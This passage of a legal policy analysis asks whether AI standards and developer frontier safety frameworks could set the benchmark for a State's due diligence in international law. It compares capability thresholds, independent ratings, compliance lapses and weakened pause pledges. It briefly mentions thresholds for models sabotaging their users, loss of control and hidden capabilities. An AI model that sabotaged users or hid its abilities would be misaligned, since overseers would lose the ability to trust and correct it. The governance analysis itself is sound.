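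None of the six has figures like those in the pulp document. Under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation must have criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but it writes them itself, and its management approves whatever risk remains. It can leave out any of the listed safeguards if it gives a reason. A developer that accepted a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster could in principle conform, provided it documented the decision properly. ISO/IEC 42005 is looser still, because it is guidance. The organisation decides the scope and timing of the assessment. If it wants to assess only "high-risk" systems, it also decides what counts as high-risk. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, likewise leaves the criteria for sensitive or restricted uses to organisations.

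NIST's framework comes closest to setting a limit. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, but it advises organisations to stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present until they can manage them. That rule of conduct is stricter than anything in California's statute. However, the framework does not define when such a risk is present, so a developer and an affected State could both cite it in their favour.

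HUDERIA and the OECD guidance rank harms instead of limiting them. Assessors using HUDERIA consider how grave an impact is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley et al., 2025) recommends similar criteria from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which also inform the OECD's work. Such a ranking would help against one kind of slanted study, in which minor harms get fifty pages and an epidemic gets a paragraph, but it cannot show whether the epidemic is likely enough to justify stopping the project.

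Acceptance of these standards is uneven. The United States supports the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, on which the AI guidance builds, and it joined the other G7 governments in endorsing the Hiroshima code in 2023. China supports neither. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed reports in the first Hiroshima round, which the OECD published in April 2025. Anthropic also announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001. If India sued the United States over an Anthropic model, that standard would already be in India's national catalogue, and Anthropic would be certified as complying with it. This is fairly close to the position of Argentina and Uruguay in 2010. But a company does not accept a standard on its government's behalf, and a State that adopts a standard for managers does not thereby agree that it measures a State's duty to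 its neighbours.

A court could draw on several documents at once, taking its list of dangers from the Hiroshima code, the headings of the assessment from ISO/IEC 42005 and the method of ranking risks from HUDERIA. It could treat all three as evidence of what a diligent State would expect to see. That evidence would be enough to fault an assessment that never considered misuse, but much less useful against one that covers every heading and too readily concludes that the risks are acceptable.

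### Objections to using these standards

Critics often say that industry writes its own rules in standards bodies. The concern is reasonable for AI, since few people outside the companies have the technical knowledge to draft standards. The committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005 has its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute, a private body in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lists a company's "risk appetite" and the "competitive landscape" among the factors that can shape its assessment process. An affected State would not describe those factors that way. Yet the European Commission also drew on information from industry for its pulp document, and the Court was right to find the result useful. Industry influence does most damage where a text leaves the important choices to the company, and ISO/IEC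 42001 lets the company decide nearly every question of how much risk is too much.

These documents also prescribe procedure without setting limits. This is only partly a valid objection to using them in court, because the duty in question is to assess, and an assessment is a procedure. UNEP's eight items contain no figures either, and a host State could add figures in a permit, as Uruguay did for chlorine compounds. Even as procedure, though, the standards lack a firm requirement for outside review. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, and a company that wants certification hires the certifier, much as Gujarat's plants hired their auditors before the reform.

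Standards also go out of date. The Court could rely in 2010 on a document from 2001 because pulp-making changes slowly, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. NIST calls its framework a living document, but the January 2023 version is still current while a revision is in progress. Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argue that voluntary standards are at least easier to update than statutes, noting that European legislators drafted the AI Act before the prominent advances in generative AI. They would put general aims and processes into law and leave detailed requirements for particular technologies to industry standards. That division suits their employer, but it is sensible up to a point, because broad headings such as misuse and affected people should last longer than any particular test. The word "current" in the 2025 opinion also gives some protection,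 since a State could not rely for long on a standard that everyone knew was obsolete.

Revision can also make a standard worse. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. None of these topics is central to a power-station attack or an epidemic, but the instruction shows that a host State can edit its own benchmark for political reasons. An affected State would therefore be wise to cite the edition in force when the developer began its project.

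The last objection is that most States had little or no part in writing these texts. The G7 has seven member countries, and the OECD and the Council of Europe consist mostly of richer or European States. ISO is more open, but sending experts to years of meetings is expensive. Reading the finished standard also costs money. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) sells for 242.18 Australian dollars, while NIST's framework is free. Judge Donoghue's warning against treating Espoo as evidence of custom applies at least as strongly to documents that are not treaties.

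How much a state's lack of say in a standard matters depends on who is relying on the standard. Argentina and Uruguay had no vote on the European pulp document, but it was fair to use it because both chose to. If Kenya cited NIST's framework against the United States, the United States could not object that it had no say in it. Kenya could raise that objection if the United States cited the framework to show that it had done enough for Kenya, and a court should then give the framework less weight.

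## Developer safety frameworks as the benchmark

The public standards on AI leave each company to decide how much risk to accept. Developers make that decision in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks are more specific about frontier models than anything from ISO or NIST, but each developer writes the framework it has to meet.

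METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of developer safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so. Six other signatories had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

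### How a framework works

The developer first names the catastrophes it will watch for, usually some combination of cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. For each, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous. It then tests its models. If one reaches the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Someone in the company then decides whether to go ahead. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should commit the developer to pausing if the safeguards are not good enough.

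Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, July) requires something close to an impact assessment. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that covers the dangers it considered, its test results, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the limitations of its own argument, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. California's statute does not require developers to admit such uncertainty.

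The timing is less satisfactory, because a Risk Report covers models that Anthropic has already released or is using internally. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The August report describes a review before internal use, but the policy does not require a Risk Report before training begins.

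Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. If the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties, it still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, also uses capability levels.

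The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, three of the best-known Chinese developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains models, published one with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. A benchmark drawn from company frameworks would still be largely American, and an affected State could use it more easily against the United States than against China.

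### How far the thresholds agree

A benchmark needs a shared standard, and the frameworks come closest to one on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold covers a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Similarly, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework applied to a model that helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to the expected harm on a severe scale, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

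All three companies check whether a model lets people do dangerous things they could not have done without it. That is probably enough agreement for a court to find that a careful developer tests for this danger. But none of the companies gives a figure for how much help is too much.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For its higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with the help available from the best AI models of 2023. The later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous because that baseline already includes some help from AI.

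That higher threshold applies to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if the model could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's "Critical" level also covers novel threats and models that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

The companies agree less on which dangers to include. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: the two on weapons, one on AI systems that are used in sensitive roles and might sabotage their users, and one on automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although the Future of Life Institute reports that the company's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic went beyond its policy by restricting access to Mythos.

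OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds. If a model could help an attacker shut down foreign power stations, a court could find a relevant threshold in OpenAI's framework but not in Anthropic's.

### Independent ratings

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, rated the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked them for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, the median was 18, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list.

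These scores measure texts against a deliberately demanding standard. A careful company with a vague policy would score lower than a company that ignored a detailed one. A threshold earned credit even if it was too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced.

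The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and the reviewers chose their own weights, so the exact grades matter less than the reviewers' reasons for them.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
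|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for their safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The Institute explained that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It criticized the American companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

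METR compared the policies without scoring them. It found that the three earliest, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, and all allowed for later changes. An intention to explore oversight commits a company to little. On this evidence, a court could find that the frameworks share a structure and address a few of the same dangers, but not that they set a common limit on risk.

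### Whether developers follow their frameworks

Developers have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models from theft. Stelling and colleagues report that Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the document that normally reports test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share them. They also report that Grok 4 exceeded cyber thresholds that xAI had set in a draft of the framework, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published that August.

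The most complete record concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company considers the threshold met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

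Anthropic estimated in its August Risk Report that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report and, in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it "plausible" that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by METR's calculation, the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

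Zinner also reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that twenty days later the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

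This episode counts partly in the frameworks' favour. An outside reviewer with access to private data publicly disagreed with the company, and the company later declared, at an awkward moment, that its own threshold had been met. The blogger thezvi had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model crossed a threshold without seeming harmful would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic had adjusted this threshold in July but did not revise it again in November to avoid the result.

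But other States would have found the process hard to follow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner found no announcement of the November decision outside the share prospectus, so a foreign ministry would have had to read that document to learn of the decision.

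It is also unclear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but the day before the filing, the company wrote that its newest model did not seem to have crossed it. The policy also does not clearly require the pause, because it commits Anthropic to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead. It allows the company to pause at other times, but another State cannot rely on a voluntary pause.

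Safeguards can also fail unintentionally. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected the company's rating for known chemical and biological weapons, a danger for which its policy relies heavily on filters. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, but an official who had read only the policy would have assumed the filters were working.

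In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It has since released models under that name. Whether it kept to its own safety framework depends on whether the safeguards were sufficient, which OpenAI judges itself. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group.

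### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some early changes followed its own lapses. Anthropic (2026) admits that it once completed its tests three days after the original version's three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. Anthropic had also failed to design some tests to show the safety margin the policy required, and it replaced that requirement with a more general one. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but a mill could not have rewritten its own permit after missing a deadline.

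The largest change came in February 2026. The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company had originally promised to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

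Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument and may be sound for a company, but it would be a poor defence for a host State, because the no-harm rule binds each State separately and a government can restrain all the developers on its territory at once.

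OpenAI's 2025 revision also took account of competitors. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can tighten its safeguards and also allow itself to release more dangerous models.

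The same revision removed political manipulation from the framework and left it to the company's terms of service. But the European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, has a heading for it. Public regulation seems to have brought back a topic that the company had dropped.

A revision can also tighten a framework. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest as an improvement because it requires better security against insiders and well-resourced non-State attackers. The analysis also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

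The most important commitment, though, is to pause unilaterally when approaching a danger line, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to do so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

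### The case for using them

The frameworks remain the most detailed public account of what a careful frontier developer should look for. An assessor following ISO/IEC 42005 would consider misuse by a model's intended users. Anthropic's policy describes the attacker, the attacker's training and budget, and the weapon. A court with only the ISO standard would need experts to supply those details.

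Frequent revision can also help, because a threshold from July 2026 is more likely to fit the models of late 2026 than a public standard from 2023 is. Developers know their own systems, which is a good reason to use their description of the danger even if a court distrusts their conclusion about it.

A developer also could not easily call a test unreasonable after promising in its own framework to run it. A host State is in a weaker position to object to such a framework if its own legislation requires the company to follow it, as California's does.

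Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition spreads good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, frameworks should converge on the better ones. The spread of frameworks since 2023 supports this view, but the retreat from pause commitments suggests that competition can also spread weaker commitments.

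### The case against

The most obvious objection is that a company can lower the standard by which others will judge it. It can do so for commercial reasons or because a rival has lowered its own, and outsiders may not be able to distinguish this from a change based on what the company has actually learned. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

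Outside reviewers reduce this problem but don't solve it. Under its policy, Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and avoids those who depend entirely on continued business from it or similar firms. These rules are better than Gujarat's were before its reform, but Anthropic still selects the reviewer, subject to the Trust's approval.

Frameworks also contain little about particular foreign States. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions threats to "international security" and the global balance of power, so the company does consider harm outside the United States. But it does not commit to assessing whether Kenya's hospitals could cope with an epidemic, or whether Brazil's power stations have weaker defences than those in Texas. It defines catastrophic risk by examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. As with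 California's definition, a State could suffer significant harm well below that level.

When the company weighs benefits against risks, it may count as a benefit something that some affected States would consider a harm. For example, one of Amodei's reasons for continuing to develop AI is that authoritarian States must not build advanced AI first. Affected States might also fear the host State's own armed forces. The Future of Life Institute notes that several American developers that once banned military uses now seek defence partnerships. A policy written mainly to stop terrorists and runaway AI would do little to address these fears.

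### Floor, ceiling or evidence of what is feasible

An affected State could treat a framework as a minimum standard, arguing that a government is careless if it accepts less than its own developers promise. Suppose the United States let a well-funded start-up train a powerful model without testing whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The start-up's revenue might be too low for the main duties under California law to apply, but the affected State could point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat that test as basic. The comparison is supported by the rule that a State exercising due diligence must consider current standards, particularly where several developers agree.

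Domestic adoption gives a stronger basis for treating a developer's safety framework as a minimum standard for impact assessments. Once a statute requires the developer to follow its framework, the host State has a legal rule to enforce, and it would struggle to show vigilance if it ignored a known breach. The other two routes are weaker because a treaty clause that refers to international technical bodies would not cover a company's framework, and the United States might refuse to accept a private policy as a measure of its own conduct.

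If developers' safety frameworks set the minimum for an impact assessment, developers can lower that minimum. They would also have a reason to promise less if foreign governments could use their promises in court. If a developer weakened its framework, an affected State could cite the version in force when the project began, as it would with a public standard, and could ask the host State why it accepted the change. The incentive to promise less has no good solution while the commitments remain voluntary. A host State could largely remove it by writing the stronger commitments into law, so that a company gained nothing by withdrawing them.

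A host State would prefer to treat the framework as a ceiling, so that a developer's compliance proved the State's diligence. Its best argument would be that *Pulp Mills* leaves the content of impact assessments to domestic law, which in turn refers to the framework. But *Pulp Mills* also requires due diligence, and a State that adopts whatever a company writes has exercised little judgement of its own. Compliance with a private policy can hardly prove that a State has done enough when even full compliance with the climate treaties only "suggests" it.

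The European pulp document served almost as an upper limit on what Uruguay had to do, because Argentina had accepted it too. An affected State is unlikely to accept the developer's own policy in the same way. Anthropic's framework would also weaken the argument that following the developer's policy is enough, because it lists the company's plans alongside more demanding measures that the company thinks the whole industry needs to keep catastrophic risk low. A government would find it hard to argue in court that the company's plans were sufficient when the company itself recommends that governments require more.

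Frameworks are most useful as evidence of what is feasible. Under due diligence, a State should use readily available means of dealing with a danger, and a developer's promise is some evidence that those means exist. Stelling and colleagues provide a rough measure of what is feasible. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This score is based on written commitments, so it does not prove that companies can carry them out, and a small developer might find some of the measures too expensive.

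What developers have done is better evidence of what is feasible than what they have promised. METR has reviewed a developer's private risk assessment and published its disagreements. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees'. A government that let another large developer refuse all outside scrutiny could not easily claim that trade secrets made scrutiny impossible. It could still argue that a different method was better, because feasibility shows only that a measure was available.

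A framework can also still be used this way after most revisions. If Anthropic ended outside reviews next year, the earlier ones would still show that a company can have such a review without giving its secrets to competitors. In the power-station case, the affected State could likewise cite OpenAI's cyber threshold to show that a developer can look for the danger before release, even if the company that trained the model had no such threshold in its own framework.
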